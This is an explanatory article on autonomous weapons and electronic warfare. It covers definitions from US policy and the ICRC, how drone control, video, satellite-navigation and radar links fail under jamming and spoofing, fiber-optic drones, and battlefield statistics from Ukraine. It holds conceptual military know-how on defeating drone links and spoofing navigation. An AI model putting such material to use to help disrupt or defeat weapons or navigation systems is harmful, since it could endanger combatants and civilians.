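# Autonomous weapons and electronic warfare: how communication, radar and navigation links fail

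## What autonomous weapons use radio signals for

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Electronic warfare is military action to use, deny or protect radio, radar and other electromagnetic signals. It matters to autonomous weapons because most uncrewed weapons, autonomous or not, depend on such signals. They receive orders and send back pictures by radio, and they find their position from satellite signals. Radar first detects many of their targets. An opponent who can block, imitate or trace these signals can often defeat the weapon without hitting it.

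This weakness is also a main argument for autonomy. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 Center for Strategic and International Studies paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, describes the link between a drone and its operator as a tether. When interference, hills or distance cut that link, most of today's systems crash or drift off course. A former Pentagon official argues in the defense journal War on the Rocks that electronic warfare against remotely piloted systems has made AI-enabled weapons necessary. Both pieces advocate more autonomy, a remedy that is much more contested than their premise that remotely flown weapons depend on their links.

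### Two definitions

Most writers start from the definition in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." Selecting means identifying a particular target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement, and engaging means using force against them. A weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can override it, as long as it could carry on without that person.

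Under the directive, whether a weapon is autonomous depends on who selects the target, and the glossary defines selection narrowly. If an operator chooses a particular formation of tanks, a weapon that then finds and hits those tanks is only semi-autonomous. If the operator's instruction amounts to "any tank of this model", the operator has chosen a type of target and the weapon selects which tanks to hit. The 2012 version of the directive referred to "a human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new version drops the word "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the change matters less than it first seems to.

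The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, describes autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) as weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors trigger the use of force when what they measure (heat, shape, speed or a radar signature) matches a generalized "target profile". The ICRC notes in introducing the paper that the user therefore does not choose or even know the specific target, or exactly when and where the weapon will strike.

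The two definitions mostly cover the same weapons. Neither includes a weapon that only navigates by itself or steers itself onto a target a person has already chosen. However, the ICRC counts a mine as an unsophisticated autonomous weapon, while the directive excludes mines from its scope, along with cyber capabilities and munitions that an operator guides by hand. This exclusion limits where the American policy applies more than it reflects a disagreement about meaning, since a mine fits the directive's wording well enough.

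A less obvious gap concerns missiles that lock on to a target after launch. The directive classes such a missile as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics maximize the chance that the seeker, when it switches on, will detect only the targets an operator selected. Under the ICRC's wording, the classification depends on what triggers the strike, which may well be a sensor matching a profile. But the ICRC exempts "locking on" to pre-defined targets, so the missile could be classed either way. This case matters here because the target may move between launch and lock-on, and without a link nobody can send the missile the target's new position.

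Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, treat the American and Red Cross definitions as one "standard view" and find it too broad for most purposes. It includes landmines, missile-interception systems and missiles that home in on radars, some of them decades old. A loose reading would even include a propaganda chatbot that picks its own readers. They also report that a UN group of governmental experts agreed in 2026 on a definition of *lethal* autonomous weapons that is close to the American one but adds loss of life.

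The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, of June 2026, orders the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. That deadline fell in early September, so the American wording of 2023 may already have been replaced. Bondar and Mande want the definition to cover the software that assigns targets to drones as well as the drones themselves.

### Remote control, partial autonomy and full autonomy

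Under remote control, a person flies or drives the weapon from elsewhere and decides when it attacks. Under partial autonomy, a person still chooses the target, but the weapon may hold a route, recognize a vehicle on camera, track it as it moves, or handle terminal guidance, which is steering during the last part of the flight. A fully autonomous weapon also selects the target. By this definition, a mine is arguably an autonomous weapon even if it has no computer, but a drone that takes off, flies a hundred kilometers and lands by itself is not one if a person picks what it hits.

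Real systems do not always fit a single step. *Automation in Military Operations* (2022), a briefing for the British Parliament by the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, notes that one system may have several modes, each needing a different amount of human input. Britain's defense ministry therefore uses a scale of five broad levels, from "human operated" to "highly autonomous".

In this debate, the "loop" is the cycle of seeing, deciding and acting that leads to an attack. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon waits for a person to approve the attack. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human *out of* the loop, the weapon, once activated, finds, selects and attacks targets with no person involved. Some weapons fit between these categories. *The Debate About Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Has Reached a Fever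 Pitch* (Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts, 2021) gives the example of Israel's Harpy, which homes in on radars. Its users commonly program it with definite objectives, but it can circle for up to two and a half hours, which leaves some doubt about what it will strike and when.

The loop terms are not part of American law or policy. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published shortly before the 2023 revision, noted that the phrase "human in the loop" had never appeared in Defense Department policy, although it was commonly believed to be a requirement for US weapons. The directive instead calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

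The terms are still useful when discussing radio, because each arrangement needs the link for a different length of time. A weapon with a human in the loop needs it until the person approves the attack. If the link fails before then, no attack should follow. A weapon with a human on the loop needs the link throughout. If it fails, the weapon can still attack but the person can no longer stop it, unless its designers have made it break off when the link is lost. According to the ICRC, a human operator supervises almost all present autonomous weapons in real time, and many of those weapons stay in one place. A cable can connect a gun on a warship's deck to its supervisor, but most drones need a radio link for supervision.

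Reports of "autonomous" weapons in Ukraine may describe weapons that people control remotely. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which describes the field around the end of 2024, found that Ukraine had no formal definition of either "autonomy" or "autonomous weapons system". Ukrainian sources often use "autonomous" for any uncrewed platform, or for one with a basic function such as self-navigation. In the war's first fully uncrewed operation, in December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones (small drones flown through their own cameras) and no infantry, but people steered the robots by remote control throughout.

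Western writing can be just as unclear about what counts as autonomous. Bondar and Mande state that no country has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia's V2U has come closest, but later in the same paper they write that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". Britain has defined the word too narrowly. Until recently its defense ministry reserved "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", and Lundgren and Wood observe that this bar was so high that Britain could easily say it had no such weapons. The detail to look for in any report of an autonomous strike is who or what chose the target.

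### One strike and its links

Suppose a ground radar detects something moving behind the front. Radar sends out radio pulses and picks up their echoes, which show an object's distance and direction but often reveal little about what it is, so a pilot sends a reconnaissance drone to identify it. The drone navigates by satellite, calculating its position from the timing of satellite signals (GPS is the American system), and sends video to the pilot over the control link. The radar track and the video then travel over a data network to a battlefield awareness system, such as Ukraine's Delta, which is software that merges reports from many sensors into one shared picture. A commander studies the picture, decides to attack, and sends the task to a strike crew over the same network.

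The strike drone flies to the area by satellite navigation or by its pilot's view of the ground. Once it arrives, the pilot needs the control link to send commands and receive video, both to find the vehicle again and to confirm that it is the right one. If the drone has terminal guidance, the pilot marks the vehicle in the video and the drone steers itself the rest of the way. Otherwise the pilot needs the link until impact. The impact destroys the strike drone's camera, so the reconnaissance drone films the damage and sends the video over its control link and the network to the commander, who decides whether to send another strike drone.

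According to CSIS, hitting a target with a single uncrewed FPV drone takes three to six people, including the pilot, someone watching the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and the commander who decides whether to strike.

| Link | What it carries | What the weapon can still do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Control link | Commands to the weapon; video and status data back to the operator | Follow a stored route, circle or turn for home, if it has those functions; with terminal guidance, finish its approach to a target the operator has already marked |
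| Satellite navigation | Position and time, from the satellites to the weapon only | Estimate its position by inertial navigation (from its own acceleration and rotation), with an error that grows; or fly by the pilot's view of the ground |
| Radar | Echoes that give an object's distance, direction and speed | Search with cameras, heat sensors or microphones, usually at shorter range and with more trouble from weather |
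| Data network | Target reports, positions of friendly forces, assignments | Attack the target it already has, without learning that the target has moved or that other people have arrived |

Many cheap drones have none of the fallbacks in the last column. The links also differ in how much data they have to carry. Live video needs far more than a steering command, and military radio often has little capacity to spare for high-resolution images, according to a briefing from the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology. Processing the images on board reduces what the drone must send, but according to the same briefing, the system then has to behave as expected with less monitoring.

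### Electronic attack, protection and support

Armed forces usually divide electronic warfare into three parts. Electronic attack uses electromagnetic energy against an opponent. It includes jamming and spoofing, and in American doctrine also anti-radiation weapons, which home in on an opponent's radar or radio transmitter. Electronic protection keeps one's own links working under such attack, through measures such as encryption and transmitting less. Electronic support means listening for the other side's transmitters to detect, identify and locate them, so that commanders know what they face and what they might jam or strike.

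Jamming means transmitting interference so that a receiver cannot pick out the signal it needs. The victim generally notices, because the video breaks up or the navigation receiver stops giving a position. Spoofing means transmitting a false signal that a receiver accepts as real. The victim may not notice, because the receiver still gives a position, but the wrong one. For a weapon acting by itself, this can be worse than losing the signal. The Department of Defense requires autonomous weapons to keep their attacks within the area and time their commanders intended and, if they cannot, to break off or ask an operator. A weapon with a false position could leave that area while still calculating that it is inside.

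A listener can locate a transmitter by working out where its signal comes from, without interfering with it. The people operating the transmitter may get no warning before a shell arrives. This method works only against equipment that transmits, such as a pilot's control station or a radar. A satellite navigation receiver can't be located this way because it only receives. An operator can therefore lose a link to jamming or choose to shut it down to avoid being found.

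Lundgren and Wood point out that many jamming and spoofing attacks prevent everyone in an area from navigating or communicating, rather than targeting a particular platform. Those affected can include civilians and the attacking side's own drones.

### The inverse-square law

Much of the contest between a link and a jammer comes down to distance. A radio signal spreads out as it travels, like light from a bare bulb, so the same energy has to cover a larger and larger sphere. The surface of a sphere grows with the square of its radius. If a transmitter sends power $P$ equally in all directions, the power reaching each square meter at distance $d$ is

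$$S = \frac{P}{4\pi d^2}$$

A receiver gets a quarter of the power at twice the distance, a ninth at three times, and a hundredth at ten times.

If a drone is ten kilometers from its pilot and one kilometer from a jammer, and both transmitters have the same power and the same simple antenna, the jammer's signal reaches the drone a hundred times stronger than the pilot's, because $(10/1)^2 = 100$. With one hundredth of the pilot's power, the jammer's signal would be just as strong as the pilot's. These numbers are idealized for open space. The distance at which a real link fails also depends on hills and buildings, which usually weaken a signal faster than the formula predicts, on antennas, which can concentrate power in one direction, and on the link's design, which can let it tolerate a good deal of interference. But a drone on an attack run is normally flying away from its pilot and toward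 the other side's jammers, so the jammers' advantage grows with every kilometer.

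## Control and video links between operator and drone

A typical FPV drone uses two radio links. One carries commands from the pilot's transmitter to a receiver on the drone. The other carries video, usually with some status data such as battery charge, from a transmitter on the drone to the pilot's goggles. A jammer can block one link without blocking the other, and the two failures look very different to the pilot.

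If a jammer drowns out the commands, the drone stops responding to the pilot, though the picture may stay clear. The drone's receiver detects that valid commands have stopped arriving, and after a short wait the drone follows its programmed response to a lost link. If a jammer drowns out the video instead, the drone still responds to commands, but the pilot can't see where it is going. An analog picture turns to static, which pilots call "snow", while a digital one tends to freeze or disappear. A basic video transmitter only sends, so the drone can't detect that the picture has stopped arriving and doesn't start a fallback.

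In practice, the video link is weaker than the control link. In *Eyewitness to war*, Schwennesen describes visiting a Ukrainian military workshop in January 2026 whose command links had held up well against Russian jamming, while video remained "an acute vulnerability" for both sides. One engineer there told him that the Russians were trying to blind the pilot rather than seize control of the drone.

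### Why the link is weakest near the target

By the inverse-square law, a jammer 1 km from the drone has a hundredfold advantage over an equally powerful pilot 10 km away. More generally, if the pilot transmits with power $P_p$ from distance $d_p$ and the jammer with power $P_j$ from distance $d_j$, the ratio of interference to command signal at the drone is

$$\frac{J}{S} = \frac{P_j}{P_p}\left(\frac{d_p}{d_j}\right)^2$$

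If a pilot and an equally powerful jammer are 11 km apart, a drone halfway between them receives both signals at equal strength. At 8 km from the pilot, the jammer's signal is about seven times as strong as the pilot's. It is 100 times as strong at 10 km and 441 times as strong at 10.5 km. Most of the deterioration comes in the last kilometer or two, where the pilot has to find the target and aim. FPV crews typically work 10 to 15 km behind their own front line, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), so 10 km is not an extreme distance.

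The video link is vulnerable even though a jammer has to overpower its signal at the pilot's receiver, which is far from the jammer. In the example, if the drone and jammer transmitted at equal power, the interference would reach the pilot slightly weaker than the video does. But a jammer can transmit with more power because it can run off a vehicle, while the drone's transmitter runs off a small flight battery. Schwennesen reports that Russian jammers work from high ground well behind the front. Video also carries more data than commands do, so it takes up a wider slice of the radio spectrum, which makes it easier to find and drown out.

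Near the target, obstacles as well as jamming can break the connection, because these radio links need a more or less clear line between the antennas. Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, describes six months on a Ukrainian attack drone team whose pilots were often up to 10 km from their drones. As a drone came down toward its target, trees, buildings and hills began to cut the connection, and some targets were out of reach because they were behind a tall building.

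On flat ground, a row of trees ten meters high and 100 meters in front of a target can block the radio link between a drone and a pilot whose antenna is near the ground 10 km away. The trees come between the drone and the pilot once the drone has passed them and dropped below about ten meters. At 60 km/h, it may still have six seconds to fly. Jajcay's pilots sometimes dealt with this by climbing, pointing the drone at the target and letting inertia carry it the rest of the way, but this is a poor way to hit a doorway or a basement entrance.

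### What a drone does when the link is gone

Many cheap drones have no fallback when they lose the link. The drones Jajcay's team flew had no compass, satellite receiver or inertial navigation, because leaving them out saved money, and they fell out of the sky when a jammer came on. Better-equipped drones usually hover, land, return or continue.

Hovering after losing the link makes sense if the interference is brief. But the jammer is probably still there, the battery is draining, and a stationary drone is an easy target. Most FPV drones can't hover anyway, because their designs come from racing and stunt flying and are unstable at low speed.

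Landing at least ends the flight predictably. The equivalent for ground vehicles is stopping, and Romaniak and Levus include a "safe stop" among the fallbacks for the supply robots they simulated in *Adaptive software architecture for managing autonomous robotic logistics in contested environments*. But a drone that lands near the front may land among the people who jammed it, who can take it apart and study it. If it carries explosives, it endangers anyone who finds it, including civilians who come across it months later.

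To return, a drone has to work out where it is, often while satellite navigation is also failing. A Modern War Institute article, from the US military academy at West Point, describes a hypothetical reconnaissance drone that uses inertial navigation to head back toward its operator until contact resumes, then sends what it has found. An error in its estimated position would take it to the wrong place. Even if the drone returns correctly, an observer can follow it to its crew, and an armed drone arrives over its own side with its explosives on board.

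In the same article, drones that lose contact with their operators first continue with a list of preset tasks, visiting chosen areas in order and scanning for listed equipment. For a drone that only takes pictures, the worst result is usually a wasted flight. An armed drone that continues is acting on instructions that nobody can withdraw. Continuing is the most consequential of the four behaviors because AI can allow a drone to finish an attack after the link fails.

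Operators can lose control of large, expensive drones too. According to Meduza's *How drones change everything, and nothing*, Ukrainian operators lost control of a Bayraktar TB2, a Turkish-made armed drone with the wingspan of a light aircraft, on May 4, 2023, and an air defense missile shot it down over Kyiv.

### How many drones jamming stops

*Meatgrinder*, a 2023 report from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, put Ukrainian losses at about 10,000 drones a month from all causes. The report relies heavily on Ukrainian military sources. Its widely quoted figure is easy to misread as a count of jammed drones because it appears alongside an estimate that Russia had at least one major electronic warfare system for every 10 km of front. In early 2025 the same two researchers, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, estimated that 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian FPV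 drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the skill of the pilots. That figure also combines jamming with crashes, faults and gunfire.

Jajcay separates the causes. He kept statistics on his own team's sorties in the Donbas in 2024 and 2025.

| Outcome | Share of sorties |
|---|---|
| Drone hit the intended target and exploded | 43% |
| Enemy jamming brought it down | 31% |
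| Drone hit, but the warhead did not explode | about 10% |
| Own side's jamming, without warning, brought it down | about 3% |
| Interference from another drone | at least 3% |

All kinds of interference together therefore account for about 37 of the 57 percentage points of failure, or nearly two-thirds. Radio link failures probably make up a larger share, since the table has no row for drones that lost contact behind a building. The table also leaves out sorties that the team declined because of weather, faults or known jamming. Including them lowers the success rate to between 20 and 30 percent, close to RUSI's range. However, Jajcay thinks the team would have lost fewer drones to jamming if commanders had not sometimes insisted on flying where enemy jammers were almost certainly on. These figures come from one team in one hard-fought sector, but they are unusually specific.

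These figures are now out of date, and even the unit of measurement has changed. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army Research Centre based on 38 interviews, puts Ukraine's consumption at an average of more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025. A large share of these are single-use drones, which are lost whether they hit or miss, so a monthly total is no longer a good measure of jamming.

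The figures that Ukrainian forces and officials have released in 2026 mostly count drones delivered and used, but they are indirect evidence about jamming because they show how far units have moved to drones that don't use radio. In September, Vivdych (2026) reported in *20% to 70%* that drones controlled through a fiber-optic cable made up 70 percent of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. A force would be unlikely to make that change if its radio signals were getting through.

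### Transmitting gives away the pilot

A pilot's command signal can reveal the pilot's position, and the pilot has to keep transmitting for as long as the drone needs steering. The drone transmits as well. Simple radio scanners detect cheap drones and give soldiers time to take cover, according to Meduza. If the drone sends analog video, troops with a suitable receiver could also watch the picture and see what the drone was heading for, one of Molloy's interviewees explains.

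Killing a trained crew does more damage than downing a drone that costs a few hundred dollars. Forces News, a British military news service, cites the RUSI airpower researcher Justin Bronk as saying that deaths among Ukrainian drone operators rose one summer because Russian forces were targeting their hiding places. According to a 2026 RUSI report, also covered by Forces News, Russia's Rubicon drone units hunt both drone operators and jammers. Early that year, Ukrainian military sources reported that Russian forces were hunting operators around the city of Kostyantynivka, according to the Institute for the Study of War. None of these accounts establishes how often a radio signal revealed a crew's position. Reconnaissance drones also find crews by watching vehicles and footpaths, so some of these deaths might have happened without any radio transmission.

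Jammers have the same problem because they also transmit, often with much more power. A Ukrainian soldier told Molloy that his side often sends one drone to destroy the jamming station before sending the others. In March and April 2026, the Centre for Information Resilience, which verifies war footage, counted nearly 80 Ukrainian attacks on Russian air defense and electronic warfare systems, a 300 percent increase, according to the Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia*.

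### Changing channels and adding relays

The simplest way to escape a jammer is to use a channel it doesn't cover. A jammer has finite power, so the more channels it covers, the less power it can put into each one. Drone makers on both sides have therefore spread their links across the spectrum, and many newer links switch channels automatically when they meet interference.

*Jamming no longer works*, from Euromaidan Press, summarizes an account by Senior Lieutenant Ihor Shutyi, who commanded the electronic warfare company of a Ukrainian brigade. At the start of 2024 a jammer on a pickup truck worked well, and drivers told him of Russian drones dropping to the ground in front of them. By summer a vehicle needed four or five jamming modules to cover the channels in use, and by autumn it needed seven, which was more than the truck's generator could power. Infantry could barely carry the portable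 version. Molloy also finds that jammers along the front do not cover the full range of channels that drones now use.

Pilots also face limits on changing channels. In busy sectors, up to a dozen teams on Jajcay's side competed for a handful of channels, and a crew could wait half an hour for one to come free. Soldiers who fly Russia's mass-produced VT-40 have complained that it cannot change channels under jamming, although its manufacturer says it can. Digital video resists interference better than analog, but it costs more and has a longer delay. Schwennesen compares delays of 20 and 100 milliseconds. At 60 km/h, a drone travels about 30 centimeters during the shorter delay and 1.7 meters during the longer one, which is enough to miss a hatch. He found that analog still dominated among frontline FPV drones at the start of 2026, whereas Molloy describes a steady move to digital, though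 both may be right about different units.

A relay is a second transmitter, often on another drone, that hovers between the pilot and the attack drone and passes signals on. If the relay is 2 km from the attack drone and the pilot is 10 km away, the jammer's signal in the earlier example arrives four times stronger than the control signal instead of 100 times stronger. Because the relay is high up, it also restores the line of sight that the attack drone loses as it descends. Ukraine's heavy multicopters serve as relays, and some carry the smaller attack drones part of the way. Meduza considers this their most important use.

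*Very difficult to defeat* (Moroziuk, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Russia had fitted cameras to long-range attack drones and linked them in mesh networks, in which each drone can relay signals for the others. Drones that once flew to fixed coordinates can now send back a picture of Kyiv as they approach. Both sides have also connected drones through ordinary mobile phone networks, and some through satellites, which raises separate questions about who controls the service. The Kremlin's restrictions on mobile internet have annoyed ordinary Russians but had no visible effect on Ukrainian strikes, according to the Kyiv Independent.

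A relay is one more drone to launch, and it needs its own crew and battery. It also transmits, so the other side can find it and shoot it down. If that happens, every drone that depends on it loses its link at once.

### Fiber-optic cable

A fiber-optic drone replaces the radio link with a glass fiber about as thick as a hair, which unwinds from a spool on the drone as it flies. Commands and video travel through the fiber as light, so an opponent has no radio link to jam and almost no radio signal to detect. Because the spool is on the drone, the fiber stays roughly where it falls and the drone doesn't have to drag it.

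The Ukrainian radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov, known as Flash, first documented Russian fiber-optic drones on March 7, 2024, according to Molloy. From August of that year, Russia used them in large numbers against Ukrainian troops who had crossed into its Kursk region and depended on a single supply road. Sutea (2026) argues in *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* that the drones helped make the Ukrainian position untenable, and notes that Ukraine lost 25 percent more vehicles than Russia there. Part of his evidence is strike videos that Russian bloggers chose to publish, which will overstate the success rate. But he also quotes a Ukrainian medic who says supply collapsed because fiber-optic drones were watching every route.

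The cable also solves the line-of-sight problem. Pilots have flown these drones down stairwells and into basements where a radio drone would lose contact at the door. The drone can also land beside a road and wait for hours with its camera on, because no radio transmitter is draining the battery. Many drones can fly close together without interfering with each other's signals, provided their cables don't cross.

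These advantages come with physical drawbacks. Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) reports that a spool weighs more than a kilogram, which leaves less room for explosives and changes how the drone balances. This makes the drones larger and slower, and soldiers shoot at them with shotguns. Accounts differ on how easily the cable snags. Jajcay, who didn't fly the drones himself, heard from pilots who avoided them because they can't double back or circle without risking the cable. Braszko (2025), in *Fiber Optic Drones*, a publication of the US Army's Center for Army Lessons Learned, found that fast drones release the fiber cleanly even in forests, although circling an object can still break it. One of Molloy's interviewees saw fiber-optic drones in Kursk fly through thick vegetation so slowly, to avoid snagging, that soldiers could shoot them down. The cable seems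 better suited to fast, straight flight than to searching among trees.

The range of fiber-optic drones has grown quickly. In January 2026 most units flew them 15 to 25 km, and some crews were attempting 40 to 50 km. Molloy cites reports of Russian drones reaching 65 km. In November, Safronov (2026), in *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long*, found a Chinese firm offering 100 km spools on the Russian market, though this doesn't mean that a drone has carried one that far with a useful warhead.

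Supply may be the tightest limit on fiber-optic drones. Both armies get most of their fiber from China, often from the same companies. In May 2026 a Ukrainian soldier quoted by 404 Media (2026) wrote that the price of a 50 km spool had risen from $300 to $2,500 and that units were using fiber less than before. The Kyiv Independent gives the same two prices, perhaps from the same soldier, and compares them with about $350 for a basic radio drone. The raw material explains only a little of the increase. Kyiv Post's *Price of Chinese Fiber-Optic Cable Doubles as Russia Doubles Down on Drones* puts the average Chinese price at $5.83 a kilometer, up from $2.33 a year earlier, so 50 km of fiber should cost just under $300. The rest of the spool's price presumably goes to winding, which is delicate work, and to dealers selling during a shortage.

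At those prices, a long-range cable drone costs about eight times as much as a radio drone. Even if the cable drone never missed, the radio drone would be cheaper per hit as long as more than one in eight succeeded. This comparison ignores shorter spools, which cost less, and targets that radio can't reach, but it helps explain why neither side has given up radio. In January 2026 a Ukrainian officer put the fiber share at no more than 15 percent of all drones along the whole front. The National Guard's figure of 70 percent in September covers only one part of Ukraine's forces, so the two figures can't be used to measure growth. Supply has clearly recovered, though. Ukraine's defense ministry said in 2026 that it had delivered 92 percent of the previous year's total of fiber-optic drones in under four months, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic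 drone total to Front*.

The cable can also reveal the crew's location, because it leads from the drone to the pilot. A Ukrainian unit once followed Russian cables back to a drone base and struck it, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. Several cables glinting in the sun and converging on one spot can reveal a position that emits almost no radio signal. Romaniak and Levus add that a cable's limited length keeps operators close to the fighting, whereas a networked radio link could let them work from much farther back.

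### Does jamming still work?

Shutyi writes that electronic warfare is "gradually losing the battle against frontline quadcopters" and that a simple set of antenna, jammer and power source is no longer enough. This is a narrower conclusion than the headline on his account, "Jamming no longer works". He expects jammers to become something like a helmet, which may save a soldier's life but does not guarantee survival.

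Jamming does not work against drones controlled by cable. Shutyi recalls that his side had nothing to counter them with in Kursk. NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* reports that on November 19, 2026, Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to Ukraine's president, warned that Russia was increasing its use of cable-controlled, fixed-wing Molniya drones.

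The headline is overstated for radio drones. Enemy jamming brought down almost a third of Jajcay's sorties during roughly the period Shutyi describes, and when jammers were on, FPV flights became "effectively impossible". The two men's accounts differ partly because they had different tasks. Shutyi had to stop every drone that came at his brigade, on any channel, so each gap in his coverage counted as a failure. Jajcay needed one working channel all the way to the target and often didn't have it. Both armies are also willing to pay for cable, which suggests that radio links remain easy to disrupt.

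Ukraine's defenses still included jamming in December 2026. Laichter and Moroziuk (2026), in *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, describe a jamming antenna near the Belarusian border that helps keep Russian drones away from Kyiv, while the air force shoots drones down. In UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*, Beskrestnov says that two zones of jamming over the city block the long-range Shahed drones that rely on radio or GPS, but autonomous Shaheds still get through.

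## Satellite navigation and false positions

A long-range attack drone such as the Shahed can fly to fixed coordinates without a control link, as long as it can work out its position along the way. Most such weapons use satellite navigation, which gives a position almost anywhere on Earth to a cheap receiver that never transmits. Satellite navigation is vulnerable because its signals come from about 20,000 km away and are extremely faint when they arrive.

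### From travel times to a position

Every navigation satellite continually broadcasts the time and its position. The receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies that by the speed of light to get the distance. A signal from 20,000 km away takes about 67 thousandths of a second to arrive. One distance places the receiver on a sphere around that satellite. The distance to a second satellite narrows this to a circle, and the distance to a third narrows it to two points, one of which is usually far out in space.

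Three satellites would be enough if the receiver had a perfect clock. But light travels 300 meters in a millionth of a second, so a clock that is wrong by only that much makes every distance wrong by 300 meters. The satellites carry atomic clocks, while a cheap receiver has something closer to the clock in a wristwatch. The receiver therefore treats its own clock error as a fourth unknown. For a satellite at $(x_i, y_i, z_i)$, the distance it measures is

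$$\rho_i = \sqrt{(x-x_i)^2+(y-y_i)^2+(z-z_i)^2} + c\,b$$

where $(x, y, z)$ is the receiver's position, $b$ is how far its clock runs ahead, and $c$ is the speed of light. Four unknowns need four equations, and so four satellites. A receiver often has more than four in view, as RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* notes, and the extra ones can expose a measurement that doesn't fit the rest.

Satellite navigation signals are easy to drown out because a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance it travels. A jammer 20 km from the receiver is a thousand times closer than the satellite, so if both transmitted with equal power in all directions, the jammer's signal would arrive a million times stronger. The real advantage is smaller, because satellites aim their power at the Earth and receivers can pick out a signal much weaker than the noise around it, but a modest transmitter on the ground can still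 overpower a satellite.

Hills and the curve of the Earth limit a ground jammer's reach, so a soldier behind a ridge may get an accurate position while a bomb gliding overhead gets none. According to The Washington Post, Russian jamming in Ukraine spreads upward from the ground in a cone, and any guided munition or aircraft that passes through it is at risk.

### No position, or a wrong one

A weapon that loses its satellite position to jamming can switch to a backup or abort the attack, if its designers have given it either option. A spoofed weapon carries on as normal. If false signals place it 500 meters east of its true position, it steers west to compensate and comes down 500 meters west of its target.

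In its *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), the airlines' trade association IATA describes the effects of jamming as typically immediate and noticeable. It considers spoofing the greater safety risk because spoofing can put a false position on the cockpit display without setting off any warning.

People can often catch a false position by looking around. In Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens*, Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, explains that an experienced ship's crew realizes something is wrong when the screen shows the ship on land. An uncrewed weapon can make a similar check only if it has a second source of position. For example, its motion sensors can show that it did not move several kilometers in a second, even if its satellite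 position did.

### The Texas test and the Iranian claim

Humphreys and his students gave the first clear public demonstration that spoofing can move a drone. UT Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012) describes the test, which the US Department of Homeland Security invited them to conduct at White Sands, New Mexico, in late June 2012. From about a kilometer away, the team repeatedly took over the navigation of a small but sophisticated drone as it hovered. *UT Professor Warns Congress About Drone Hacking* (2012), in the university's alumni magazine, The Alcalde, reports that the false signals made the drone change altitude.

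The conditions were favorable because the drone relied on civil GPS signals, which anyone can receive and which had no encryption to prove their source. The drone was also hovering, and the team planned to try a moving one at ten kilometers the following year. The test showed that an outsider could steer a civilian drone by deceiving its receiver, but not that anyone could do this to a moving military drone.

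It is less clear how hard the spoofing was. The Alcalde calls the spoofer "relatively inexpensive", but Humphreys told Congress that July (*Taking It to the House*, 2012) that building such a device from scratch was beyond the average hacker, although new tools were bringing it within reach of "ordinary malefactors". He saw no quick, cheap fix and recommended that civil drones heavier than 18 pounds (about 8 kg) carry spoof-resistant navigation. He was at least as worried about banks, phone networks and the power grid, which take their time from GPS, because a spoofer can falsify the time as well as the position.

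In late 2011 an American drone disappeared over Iran. About a week later the Iranians displayed it intact and said they had brought it down by spoofing. *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs*, from WNCG, a research group at UT Austin, notes that the CIA was operating the drone and that neither the agency nor the Pentagon had explained the loss. The university's own account of the 2012 test says that the incident underscored the fear of spoofing but did not prove it.

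The Texas test makes Iran's claim only somewhat more plausible. A military drone would normally use encrypted GPS signals, which are far harder to imitate than the open signals used in New Mexico. A successful spoofing attack might leave an intact airframe, but so could a malfunction followed by a soft landing. Outsiders can't tell the two apart without the drone's flight records.

### GPS-guided shells and bombs in Ukraine

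There is far more evidence on jamming, most of it leaked. In May 2024 The Washington Post published findings from confidential Ukrainian military assessments written between the fall of 2023 and April 2024. The table combines those assessments with what Ukrainian officials told the newspaper.

| Weapon | Reported results | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Excalibur artillery shell | Over 50% hit their targets in early 2023; under 10% several months later | Ukrainian assessment |
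| JDAM guided bomb | Misses of about 20 meters to 1.2 km within weeks of its introduction; hit rate still above 60% for much of the year | Ukrainian assessment |
| Rockets from HIMARS launchers | Jamming can cause misses of 15 meters or more | Interviews with officials |
| GBU-39 small bomb, dropped from aircraft | Nearly 90% hit their targets | Ukrainian assessment |

Without jamming, the Excalibur shell lands within ten meters of its aim point, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office. The Ukrainian assessment blamed Russian jamming for the shell's sharp decline in performance, and the officials interviewed said Washington had stopped sending the shells because so many failed.

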